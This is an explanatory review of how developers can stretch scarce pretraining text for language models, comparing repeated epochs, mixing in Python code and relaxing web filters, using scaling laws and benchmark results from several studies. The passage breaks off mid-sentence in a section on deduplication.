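# Code mixing and data filtering as ways to stretch scarce text data

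## What it means to run short of text, and what a repeated token is worth

A language model is trained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly web pages. A token is about 0.8 of an English word. The model's average error on text kept out of training is called the loss, and lower is better. For years developers have improved models largely by making them bigger and training them on more tokens, which only works while people have written enough text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power spent on training quadruples yearly.

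Developers who run short of good text can get more training tokens by mixing in program code or by relaxing the filters that discard low-quality or duplicated pages. A simpler option is to train on the same text again. Code and looser filters are therefore worth using only if they help the model more than a second or a tenth pass over the same text would.

### Why bigger models need more text

The standard account of how loss depends on size and data is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

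L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain the three terms in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. E is the minimum loss, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the loss added when the model is too small to hold the patterns of language, and the third is the loss added when it is trained on too little text.

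Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a fixed compute budget forces a choice between a larger model and more tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest loss. Because the error from limited model size and the error from limited data shrink at similar rates, the best split increases parameters and tokens together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. With four times the compute, both would double. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on a similar budget because it trained on four times the data. By the same rule, a 530-billion-parameter model would need 11 trillion tokens, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023).

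The law assumes that all of those tokens are new. Suppose a developer has enough compute to train on 84 billion tokens but has only 42 billion tokens of good text. The developer can train on the good text twice (each full pass is an epoch), fill the other half of the budget with something else, such as Python code, or add pages from the raw crawl that the filter had rejected.

### The repetition law of 2023

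When Muennighoff and colleagues studied the problem, most large language models had trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against reusing data. The team trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. Most runs used C4, a cleaned crawl of the English web. To check that the results did not depend on one dataset, the team reran many of them on OSCAR, a noisier web corpus with less strict deduplication.

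Their law rests on one assumption: each rereading of a text is worth a fixed fraction less than the reading before. The fitted reduction is about 6%. Adding up the passes and simplifying gives a formula for effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would produce the same loss:

D' = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one), and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeated tokens lose value. A fit to 182 of the runs gave R* ≈ 15.

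For four epochs, R = 3, so the bracket is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 0.18. Multiplying by 15 gives 2.7, and adding the first pass makes four epochs worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh text. Sixteen epochs are worth about 10.5. As R grows, the bracket approaches 1, so the total never exceeds 16 epochs of fresh text.

The largest test used an 8.7-billion-parameter model. Its loss after four epochs on 44 billion tokens was 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion. This result is the main source of the common rule that repeating data for four epochs works almost as well as training on the same amount of new data.

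The rule is fair for the finished model, but it is weaker than it looks as a statement about data. At this size most of the loss is the floor E, and the data term contributes only about 0.16 to a total near 2.2 on the curve that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to C4. Removing a sixth of the fresh text would raise the loss on that curve by the same half percent. By this measure, the four epochs were worth about 3.3 epochs of fresh text. This is rough arithmetic from a single pair of runs, but it shows that a tiny gap in loss can correspond to a sizeable gap in data.

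The formula also allows repetition to become useless but never harmful, whereas in the experiments loss eventually rose. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and left most such runs out of the fit, arguing that a developer can always stop training before loss starts to rise.

### What later work changed

Kim and colleagues studied the harmful range directly by training models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, adding epochs or parameters lowered the loss at first and then raised it. The models were overfitting, which means they learned the particulars of their training text at the expense of performance on text they had not seen.

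Their remedy was weight decay, a standard technique that pulls the parameters towards zero during training. The best strength for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay, learning rate and epoch count tuned together, loss kept falling as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest size they trained. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much data to match the limit of the tuned one. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models raised the figure to 5.17. Both figures are extrapolations to infinitely large models. Among the models they trained, the best result was 2.09 times for a single model and 3.75 times for a group of five.

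The worth of a repeated token depends partly on the training recipe. The 2026 refits of the repetition law support this. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the 2023 formula to new runs on FineWeb, another filtered web corpus, at two strengths of weight decay. They then fitted it to the 2023 team's own C4 runs with a corrected baseline. The last three columns below are calculated by putting each R* into the formula, and give values in epochs of fresh text.

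| Runs behind the fit | R* | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, as published in 2023 | 15 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 16 |
| FineWeb, usual weight decay | 7.75 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| FineWeb, strong weight decay | 14 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 15 |
| C4, refitted in 2026 | 24 | 3.8 | 12.1 | 25 |

The value of four epochs hardly changes, but the ceiling, which is the number that matters when training for many epochs on a fixed stock of text, changes by a factor of nearly three.

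The formula probably has the wrong shape. On the FineWeb runs with usual weight decay, it explains 58% of the variation in loss among multi-epoch models, while a different law from Lovelace and colleagues explains 95%, also with one fitted constant for repetition, P. Their law counts every repeated token as fresh and then adds a penalty, P × R × N/U, which grows with the number of repetitions (R) and with the size of the model relative to its unique text (N/U). Strong weight decay cuts P by about 70%.

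The new law also reverses the 2023 advice to use smaller models and more epochs. The full 2023 law led to that advice because it discounts surplus parameters even faster than repeated tokens. Lovelace and colleagues trace this to the baseline, which the 2023 team had fitted to another group's runs, and find that the advice reverses when the baseline is refitted to the 2023 team's own runs. They also tested both recommendations with 500 million unique tokens and equal compute. The 2023 recommendation was 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and theirs was 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model did clearly better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error derived from the loss) of 17.7 against 19.3.

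Other refits agree that the law should account for model size, but they do so in different ways. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the penalty for having little unique text grows with model size, which the Chinchilla form cannot express. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, keep the 2023 formula but let R* shrink as models grow and as tokens per parameter increase. Their fit implies that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio, and that larger models should repeat data less. Their largest model had 600 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation.

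*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measures the value of repeated tokens most directly. For each model size, Chai and Xiong trained on varying amounts of fresh text for one epoch. They used these results to find how much fresh text would have given the same loss as any run on repeated text, without fitting a scaling law. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens, but the value dropped quickly in later epochs. Near compute-optimal budgets, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs.

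This gives repeated tokens much less value than the 2023 law does. If they average half the value of fresh tokens at five epochs, those five epochs are worth three epochs of fresh text, where the 2023 formula gives 4.5. Yet Chai and Xiong also calculate that training for four epochs near the Chinchilla ratio raises loss only very slightly, in line with the 2023 result. Both findings can hold because loss changes so little with the amount of data in this range. Four epochs are still a good choice for a developer who wants a good model, but on these measurements, multiplying the world's stock of text by nearly four overstates how much text is effectively available.

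The same experiments explain why earlier studies disagreed about model size. With the unique text fixed at 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to fewer than four for a 2-billion-parameter one. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near four on web text. When text runs out, models grow but the corpus does not, so the less favourable case, with fixed text, is the relevant one. Chai and Xiong find that repetition holds its value better when a model gets more tokens per parameter, whereas Qin and colleagues find the opposite. Chai and Xiong's method seems safer, since small errors in a fitted loss curve turn into large errors in the inferred value of a token. But they used no weight decay, which probably makes repetition look worse than it has to be.

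How far better training recipes can push the limit on repetition is still unclear. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 billion unique tokens. At a conventional batch size (the amount of text processed between parameter updates), the best result came after 8 epochs. A smaller batch moved it to 20, and regrouping the documents into new sequences at every epoch, together with changes to how the model stores its vocabulary, moved it to 32. Loss fell at each step, from 3.124 to 2.977 to 2.946. These epoch counts mark where repetition stops helping, which is a much weaker condition than a repeated token being worth as much as a fresh one. Small batches also make training slow. Min extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens could need over 20 years of training to get near its best loss.

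Other methods give smaller gains. Xu and colleagues added a training task that hid random tokens from the model, on top of strong weight decay, and estimate that this had the same effect as 1.3 times as much unique text. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that the returns from repeating text start to diminish later with sparse models.

### A test bench for code and filters

All of these comparisons use loss, which works because the models within each comparison train on the same kind of text. Adding code or loosening the filters changes the kind of text. If one model trained half on Python and another only on web pages, the difference in their loss on held-out web pages would partly reflect how closely each model's training data resembled those pages. Testing each model on its own mixture would be no better, since some kinds of text are easier to predict than others.

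Muennighoff and colleagues therefore switched to measuring performance on tasks. They trained models of 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens each, varying where the tokens came from, and tested them on 19 natural-language tasks, including answering science questions, choosing the right ending for a story and summarising news. They ran each model on each task six times, with zero to five worked examples in the prompt, which gave 114 scores per model. They then rescaled the scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 100, and averaged them. On a yes-or-no task, for example, 55% correct becomes a score of 10. Otherwise the average would depend heavily on the writing tasks, where random guessing already scores 0.

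Models trained on C4 text scored 22.1 on average with one epoch of unique text, 22.8 with four epochs of repeated text, 20.6 with fourteen, and 15.2 with forty-four. Each average comes from five models trained from different random starts, and the standard error of the one-epoch average was 1.7 points. The damage from forty-four epochs is therefore easy to detect on this benchmark, but a real difference of a point or two could go undetected.

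One of the 19 tasks, bAbI, is a set of small reasoning puzzles that require keeping track of a changing situation. Every model trained only on C4 scored zero on it, while models trained on OSCAR did not. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that code explains the difference, because the makers of C4 had removed everything that looked like code, while OSCAR still contained some.

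## Program code in place of text

Muennighoff and colleagues then tested how mixing Python into C4 affected the scores. They kept the model size and the total of 84 billion tokens fixed and replaced between 10% and 90% of the text with Python from The Stack, a collection of openly licensed source code. They again averaged the scores of five models for each mix. None of the 19 tasks involves programming.

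The average score was 22.1 with no code, 23.8 with 50% code and 19.3 with 90%. "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" concludes that Python can replace up to half of the text without harm, so a developer with 42 billion tokens of text can train as if they had 84 billion. Doubling the data with code and then training on the mixture for four epochs gives eight times as many tokens, which the paper predicts will be as good as eight times as much unique data.

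The eightfold figure multiplies a doubling from adding code by a fourfold gain from training for four epochs, and the two results come from separate sets of experiments. Later measurements of repetition support a gain of less than fourfold from four epochs. The detailed scores also support the doubling from code less strongly than the average score does.

### Gains and losses behind the average

The average score rose by 1.7 points between no code and 50% code. The bAbI puzzles account for 1.2 of those points, because the score on that task went from 0 to 23.2. CB, an inference test with only 56 questions, contributed at least as much as the rest of the rise, and its text-only score had a standard error of 7.2 points. Gains and losses across the other 17 tasks roughly cancel.

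Most of the gains were on tasks that involve turning structured data into sentences. The score on WebNLG, where the input is a set of database-style facts, rose from 4.8 to 10.4. Everyday common sense accounted for most of the losses. As the share of code went from 10% to 50%, scores fell from 29.4 to 26.3 on HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of an ordinary scene) and from 17.4 to 14.2 on WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The 10% mix is a better baseline for this comparison than text alone because the text-only HellaSwag scores varied so much between runs.

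The smaller models, with 2.8 billion parameters, did worse. Replacing half of their text with code lowered the average score without bAbI from 22.0 to 20.1 on C4 and from 19.6 to 17.9 on OSCAR. The standard error of the text-only average was 0.5 for both datasets, so these drops are probably real. On OSCAR, the bAbI score rose only from 15.5 to 15.9. The large bAbI gain on C4 therefore seems to come from adding code to a dataset that lacked it. A developer whose web text still contains some code probably has that gain already.

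### Python or a second reading

To compare adding Python with repeating text, Muennighoff and colleagues trained some models on 42 billion tokens of text plus 42 billion of Python, and others on two passes over 42 billion tokens of text. The second group's averages without bAbI were calculated for this report from that group's task scores.

| 4.2 billion parameters, C4 | Text read twice | Text plus Python |
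|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 30.2 | 26.3 |
| WinoGrande | 17.8 | 14.2 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| WebNLG | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| bAbI | 0.0 | 23.2 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 22.3 | 23.8 |
| Average without bAbI | 23.5 | 23.8 |

Without bAbI this is a tie. At 2.8 billion parameters, the second reading scored higher even with bAbI included, by 20.4 to 19.9 on C4 and 18.5 to 17.8 on OSCAR. On this benchmark, then, Python did about as well as a second reading of the text at one size and slightly worse at the other. It was better for some abilities and worse for others, which is a reason to mix in some code but a poor reason to count each code token as a text token.

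### The missing control

A model trained on half Python and half text could match one trained entirely on text for two reasons. The Python might substitute for the missing text, or the missing text might have too little effect to show up in the benchmark results. A model trained for one pass over the 42 billion text tokens alone would distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

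The loss of that model can be estimated from the Chinchilla-type curve that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to C4:

L = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353 + 1488/D^0.353

With 4.2 billion parameters, the middle term is about 0.209 regardless of the amount of text. The last term is 0.207 for 84 billion tokens and 0.265 for 42 billion. Halving the text would raise the loss by about 0.06, or 2.5%, from 2.286 to 2.343.

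The text-only models give a rough idea of how much losing half the text would lower task scores. The same formula predicts a loss of 2.35 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on 55 billion tokens, almost the same as for the missing control. That model scored 20.9. If the control scored about the same, losing half the text would have lowered the larger model's score by a little over one point. The benchmark is too noisy to detect a drop that small reliably, so Muennighoff and colleagues might have found no significant deterioration even if they had removed half of the text without replacing it.

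The Python may still have helped. The half-Python model scored 23.8, nearly three points above the stand-in, and only 1.2 points of that gap come from bAbI. But models with equal loss can score differently on tasks, and training on the text twice also beat the stand-in. The result is therefore consistent with code being either a good or a mediocre substitute for text.

### Adding code without removing text

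A developer who is running out of text has no reason to throw half of it away. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, separated two kinds of experiment that bear on this. In the competitive setting the total number of tokens stays fixed, so every token of code displaces a token of text. In the additive setting the amount of text stays fixed and code comes on top. If code makes up a share m of the mixture, the total is

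total tokens = text tokens / (1 − m)

so a mixture that is half code has twice as many tokens as the text alone. The competitive setting measures whether code can stand in for text, and the additive setting measures whether it is worth having as well.

Petty and colleagues trained models of 374 million parameters, with 132 billion tokens of text as the base and five random starts for each mixture. Code made up as much as 90% of the data in the competitive setting and 50% in the additive one. They also trained text-only models on the same total number of tokens as the additive runs, which allows a comparison between added code and fresh text.

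Code helped most where the answer had a formal structure. One test asked the models to translate English sentences into logical formulas, including sentences with a familiar construction in an unfamiliar position. On the harder examples, the fitted trend rises by about 15 percentage points between no code and all code in the competitive setting, and slightly more steeply in the additive one. The additive models also did better there than text-only models trained on the same number of tokens, so adding code helped this skill more than adding the same amount of fresh text. Multiple-choice arithmetic also improved, but in the competitive setting it peaked at 40% to 50% code and then declined.

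As the share of code rose, the models got worse at other tasks, including rewriting active sentences in the passive, recognising what a speaker implies, finding the shared root of several words and answering simple factual questions such as how many legs a horse has. These scores fell even in the additive setting, where the amount of text stayed the same.

Petty and colleagues also looked at BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, excluding those about programming. They compared the observed trends with those expected by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the mixtures. On multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, code widened the spread of effects and strengthened the best quarter of them. Both results were statistically significant, but the change in the mean was not, so this test does not fully support their conclusion that code helps in aggregate.

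Extra code may hurt even when no text is missing because the models were too small to hold both. They were trained on about 350 tokens of text per parameter, against the 20 that the Chinchilla rule recommends, so model capacity was probably scarcer than data. If so, larger models should suffer less, but the reverse experiment gives some evidence against this. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, added text to a fixed amount of code and measured the loss on code. In their fitted curves, a mixture with 30% text helped a 32-million-parameter model until it had been trained on nearly 300 tokens of code per parameter. At 940 million parameters, pure code was better at every ratio of tokens to parameters. Luo and colleagues suggest that adding a different kind of data helps a small model with little to learn from, but interferes with learning in a larger one. Nobody has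 settled whether the same holds for language tasks in models with many billions of parameters, the case that matters most for the supply of text.

### How much code to use

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code shares from 0% to 100%. Reasoning in natural language was best at 25% code, 3.4% better than with none, and held up until 75%. Knowledge of the world fell from the start. It was 3.4% lower at 25% code, 31% lower at 75% and 86% lower with code alone. (All of these are relative changes.)

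Their knowledge tests, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, mostly test recall of plain facts. The 19 tasks behind the doubling claim include nothing quite like them. The closest are school science questions, and many of the others come with a passage or a set of facts to work from. Python files contain few facts about history or geography, so a benchmark with little factual recall will tend to make Python look like a better replacement for text than it is.

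In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) fitted a regression to predict the benchmark scores of 92 existing open models from their design choices. A code share of 15% to 25% gave the best balance between programming and language tasks, while about 8% was best for language tasks alone. The regression cannot establish cause, because models with different code shares also differ in many other ways, but Liu and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when they trained a few 460-million-parameter models as a check.

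These shares imply much less stretching than the original claim. Dividing by 1 − m, as in the additive setting, gives the factor by which code enlarges a fixed stock of text:

| Code share | Basis | Tokens per token of text |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Best for language tasks, Liu and colleagues | 1.09 |
| 25% | Best for reasoning, Aryabumi and colleagues | 1.33 |
| 50% | No drop in the average, Muennighoff and colleagues | 2.00 |

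Even these factors are based on counting a token of code as equal to a token of text. Developers have also already used part of the gain. According to Aryabumi and colleagues, code made up 4.5% of the training data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. A 17% share corresponds to a factor of 1.2. Developers want models that can program, so much of this code would be in the mixture whether or not text was scarce.

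No single share of code is likely to be right for every purpose. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, trained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. Mixtures that raised scores on one test of common sense often lowered them on another, so an average over such tests depends heavily on which ones it includes. They also found that one choice of web text raised inference scores by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters but lowered them by 4.4 at 1 billion. Most of the evidence on code shares comes from models within or below that range, so the exact percentages are unreliable for large models.

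The order of training may matter as much as the share of code. Aryabumi and colleagues trained one model on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. It scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, although it was trained on less than half as much text. A model that began with an even mix of code and text and then moved to mostly text scored 8.2% higher on reasoning and about 4% higher on world knowledge. This is the most encouraging result for using code to save text, because it suggests that later training on text can make up for the knowledge that code displaces. The result also held at 2.8 billion parameters, which is still far below the size of leading models.

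Code also helped in the last stage of training. Aryabumi and colleagues finished training one model on 40 billion tokens of higher-quality data, 20% of it code, and its reasoning performance rose by 3.6%. The same final stage without code left reasoning performance unchanged.

### Why code might help with language

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that code teaches models to track a changing state over a long stretch of text. Predicting the next line of a program often requires knowing a variable's current value, and a bAbI puzzle similarly requires knowing where a character has gone or what they are carrying. Petty and colleagues cite earlier work in which code training improved entity tracking, which fits this account.

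Answer format may partly explain the bAbI results. The task counts only exact matches, and the models trained on C4 scored zero at every size up to 8.7 billion parameters. Poor reasoning alone would be unlikely to produce scores of zero, because many of the questions have only a few possible answers and guesses should sometimes be right. The models may have failed to give a bare one-word answer, which they could have learned to do from a little code or a less heavily cleaned web corpus.

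*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) explains in more detail how code could teach format. It studies small models that write tool calls, which are requests in a fixed notation that another program carries out. These requests consist largely of brackets, quotation marks, colons and short names. Such tokens are common in code and rare in prose, so a model trained mostly on prose assigns them a low probability at every step. Code also contains billions of examples of brackets and quotation marks, almost all correctly paired.

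Petty and colleagues tested whether this kind of tidiness explained their gains on logical formulas and found that it generally did not. Models trained on more code were no better at balancing parentheses, but they were better at working out which word filled which role in the sentence. All of these models had first been trained for an additional 10,000 steps on the formulas, which may have taught them the notation and removed any head start from code. The results still show that something besides notation can transfer. The benefit does not extend to language in general, since code made the models worse at rewriting sentences in the passive, which also requires putting words into the right roles.

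### Good code is scarce too

Using code to save text assumes that there is code to spare. Luo and colleagues trained 117 models on code alone, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, and fitted scaling laws to the results. They then tested the predictions with three larger runs on the same compute budget:

| Parameters | Tokens of code | Tokens per parameter | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 20 | 0.2568 |
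| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 150 | 0.2538 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 424 | 0.2585 |

The best of the three used 150 tokens per parameter. The usual ratio for text is 20, so it needed 2.7 times as much data for the same compute. Using the text ratio instead raised the loss by only about 1%, which a developer short of code could accept. But the fitted law also predicts that the best ratio rises with the compute budget, which would make the shortage worse for larger models.

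Luo and colleagues attribute code's large data requirement to repetition. Programs reuse the same syntax and standard patterns, so a model learns the common forms early and then needs many more tokens to encounter a new kind of problem. If they are right, a billion tokens of ordinary code contain less new information than the count suggests, and later billions should also improve performance on language tasks less than earlier ones.

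Better code may help more than additional code. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 10% of the web code used to train a code-only model with synthetic Python problems whose solutions had passed formal verification. The model's score on natural-language reasoning rose by 9%. They had only 3.2 billion tokens of these problems for a 200-billion-token run, so the problems repeated about six times.

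## How strictly to filter when data is scarce

Developers also choose between a little good data and a lot of ordinary data when they filter web text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that the open training set DCLM-Baseline keeps about 2% of the text in a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Looser filters could therefore supply far more extra text than code can, if the rejected pages are worth training on.

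### Perplexity filtering and deduplication

Perplexity filtering keeps the documents that a reference model predicts best. Muennighoff and colleagues used a small model that predicts each token from the previous four, trained on the introductions of Wikipedia articles. They ranked every document in C4 by its perplexity under this model and kept the lowest quarter. This favours text that resembles an encyclopedia, so the filter penalises pages of product codes but might also penalise good poems.

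Deduplication removes copied text. The software sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, which puts identical passages next to each other. Muennighoff and colleagues then removed any document that shared at least 100 consecutive characters, roughly one sentence, with another. A shared legal notice could be enough to remove a page. As they describe the rule, it removes all the overlapping documents without keeping one copy.

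OSCAR was too large for the researchers to deduplicate in full on their computers, so they indexed a quarter of it. For the smaller model, they deduplicated only that quarter, which left 9 billion tokens. For the larger model, they removed every document in OSCAR that overlapped with the indexed quarter, which left 94 billion.

### The filter tests of 2023

The models trained on 55 or 84 billion tokens in total, repeating the filtered data where necessary. Training on 84 billion tokens took nearly two epochs of the perplexity-filtered C4 or four of the deduplicated C4. The scores are averages over the same 19 tasks as in the code experiments.

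| Training data | Tokens left | 2.8 billion parameters | 4.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, unfiltered | 178 billion | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| C4, most predictable 25% | 44 billion | 21.0 | 25.3 |
| C4, most predictable 50% | 89 billion | 21.3 | 24.7 |
| C4, middle 50% | 89 billion | not tested | 24.0 |
| C4, deduplicated | 21 billion | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| OSCAR, unfiltered | over 300 billion | 19.4 | 21.4 |
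| OSCAR, most predictable 25% | 80 billion | 20.1 | 23.3 |
| OSCAR, deduplicated | 9 or 94 billion | 21.2 | 22.8 |

Perplexity filtering raised the C4 average by 3.1 points at the larger size and by only 0.1 at the smaller one. Each filtered score comes from a single model. The five unfiltered models behind the 22.2 average had a standard error of 1.4, so single models typically differ from the average by about 3 points, and the 3.1-point gain could be chance. Some tasks where scores vary less between models give stronger evidence of a real gain. Scores rose from 18.7 to 24.9 on WinoGrande and from 62.8 to 65.5 on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story. Each gain is more than twice the usual spread between single models on that task.

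The middle half of C4 also beat the unfiltered data, although it leaves out the most predictable quarter. Part of the benefit may therefore come from removing the worst pages, and a filter that did only that would keep three quarters of the text. However, scores on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about everyday objects, were lower with the strictest perplexity filter than with no filter in all four comparisons, perhaps because encyclopedia-like text contains few household instructions.

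Deduplication lowered the C4 average at both model sizes, but nearly all of the drop came from CB (the very small inference test) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). The models trained on deduplicated data scored close to chance on both tasks. On five common-sense tests, they scored higher than the models trained on unfiltered data at both sizes. On OSCAR, deduplication raised the average, even for the smaller model, which was trained on its 9 billion tokens about six times.

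Muennighoff and colleagues recommend filtering only noisy datasets, but note that their benchmark could not measure some benefits of filtering. For example, deduplication makes models less likely to memorise their training text, which matters for privacy. The team also tested the ROOTS filter, a set of rules for removing very short, repetitive or offensive documents. It made little difference to the OSCAR averages (19.1 and 22.0), but might still make a model's output less obscene.

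### A law for the quality–quantity tradeoff

The two training budgets in these tests were too close together to show whether the best filter changes as training gets longer. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied this directly, but they trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and not language models. Their law starts from a standard power curve:

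y = a·n^b + d

Here y is the model's error after n training samples, d is the error that no amount of data can remove, and a is a constant. The exponent b is negative and measures the quality of the data. Doubling the data removes 12% of the reducible error if b is −0.18, but only 7% if b is −0.10.

Repetition weakens b. After k repetitions its value is

b·(1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ, the half-life, is the number of repetitions that halves it. To predict the error after several epochs, Goyal and colleagues apply each epoch's own b to the growth in samples during that epoch:

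y = a·n₁^b₁ · (n₂/n₁)^b₂ · (n₃/n₂)^b₃ · … + d

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the total samples seen by the end of each epoch.

They ranked 128 million image–caption pairs by how well the caption matched the image, ignoring any text inside the image. They split the ranking into tenths and trained separate models on each of the top four. The fitted b was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth.

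At any moment in training, b alone determines whether the next sample should come from one group or the other, because the current error and the number of samples so far are the same either way. The best data becomes no more useful than fresh data from the fourth tenth when

0.18 × (1/2)^(k/τ) = 0.10

which gives k/τ = log₂(1.8), or about 0.85 half-lives. Goyal and colleagues report that the best tenth fell below the fourth after four epochs, which would put its half-life at roughly four repetitions.

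Under their rule for mixtures, combining p groups of equal size gives a mixture whose b is the average of the groups' current values, and makes each group's half-life p times as long. The half-life grows because CLIP models compare each image with other images' captions as well as its own, so doubling the data quadruples the number of possible comparisons.

Suppose that the best and fourth tenths both have a half-life of four repetitions. On the eighth pass over the best tenth alone, b has shrunk to −0.054. A model trained for just as long on both tenths would be on its fourth pass, with b at −0.108, so its next sample would be worth about twice as much. Language models make no such comparisons between samples, so the mixture's longer half-life may not apply to them. Without it, the mixture's b would be −0.083, a smaller but still clear advantage.

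For the full pool, the law predicts that it is best to keep the top 10% for training runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20% for 100 to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs. The first switch comes after about eight passes over the top 10%, and the second after about 14 passes over the top 20%. Goyal and colleagues fitted these curves without training on any mixtures, then trained models on some mixtures as a check and found that the models' errors were close to the predictions.

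The filter behind LAION, a well-known image–caption dataset, keeps about 10% of pairs. It raised average accuracy by 7.5% when the model trained on 128 million samples, counting repeats. Beyond about 450 million samples, or 35 passes over the filtered data, training on the unfiltered pool worked better. This shows only that using unfiltered data can beat filtering strictly. Among the cut-offs tested for the caption-matching score, keeping the top 30% of pairs worked best at 640 million samples.

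Goyal and colleagues considered using effective data, as the 2023 repetition law does, but rejected it because it assumes that b stays fixed however often the data repeats. In a mixture, the groups lose value at different rates, so their shares of the effective data change during training, and the average b changes with them. Forcing all groups to lose value at the same rate removes this contradiction, but it made the fit much worse. The objection does not apply to the original repetition law, which deals with a single dataset.

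They acknowledge that all their own runs used one batch size, although CLIP training is sensitive to batch size. They don't know whether the fitted constants would hold for a pool 100 times larger, and mixing groups may change the diversity of the data in ways their simple rule misses.

### Testing the tradeoff on text

The best text filter also becomes less strict as compute grows, even when no data is repeated. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes BETR, a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. Based on more than 500 training runs, the paper estimates that the best share of the data to keep rises from 3% at 10^20 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to 30% at 10^23. The 30% figure is an extrapolation, since the largest runs used 10^22. The paper attributes the trend to larger models benefiting more from diverse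 data.

Repetition adds to the effect. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a quality classifier to divide web text into bands. They mixed each band with unlimited ordinary web text and trained models of about 100 million parameters. The 95th–99th percentile band gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion training tokens, and the broader 90th–99th band gave the lowest loss after that. By 30 billion tokens, the broader band's loss was 2.33, against 2.80 for the top 1%.

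That gap exaggerates the case for looser filters. The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens, and Sedova and colleagues never made it less than 10% of the mixture. At 30 billion tokens, even that share repeats the data more than 100 times, whereas their other experiments found that 15 to 20 repetitions were optimal. A smaller share of the best data might have done much better. When they made all bands the same size, the top 1% performed best. With pools ten times larger, the 95th–99th band stayed ahead throughout. The tradeoff therefore depends on how many times the good data has to repeat, as well as on its quality.

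The same team tested a version of the CLIP law on text. It predicted loss fairly well for some mixtures, but for the quality bands its predictions were worse than guessing the average. Even so, it was slightly better than the team's own law for choosing the proportions of those mixtures. Using a single count of effective data for the whole mixture failed on all four kinds of mixture they tested, which supports Goyal and colleagues' objection. The law that predicted loss best also uses effective data, but it discounts repeated tokens only in the scarce source and gives that source its own weight. Effective data can therefore work for mixtures if each source is counted separately.

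Better training can delay the point at which a looser filter becomes the better choice. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared RefinedWeb with DCLM-Baseline, which keeps only the best tenth of RefinedWeb. Ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline beat one epoch of RefinedWeb at every compute budget they tried, but this result depended on stronger weight decay. For a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens, doubling the weight decay raised the ten-epoch score from 0.489 to 0.523, compared with 0.550 for one epoch of fresh DCLM-Baseline data.

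This is a strong result for filtering, since ten epochs is well past the usual four-epoch rule. But the loosely filtered dataset was used for only one epoch. Fang and colleagues expect that if data were much scarcer than compute, repeating RefinedWeb a couple of times would work better than repeating DCLM-Baseline many times.

They also found a reason to be careful with deduplication. DCLM-Baseline still contains many copies, because its makers deduplicated it in separate pieces. Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens chosen from it in different ways:

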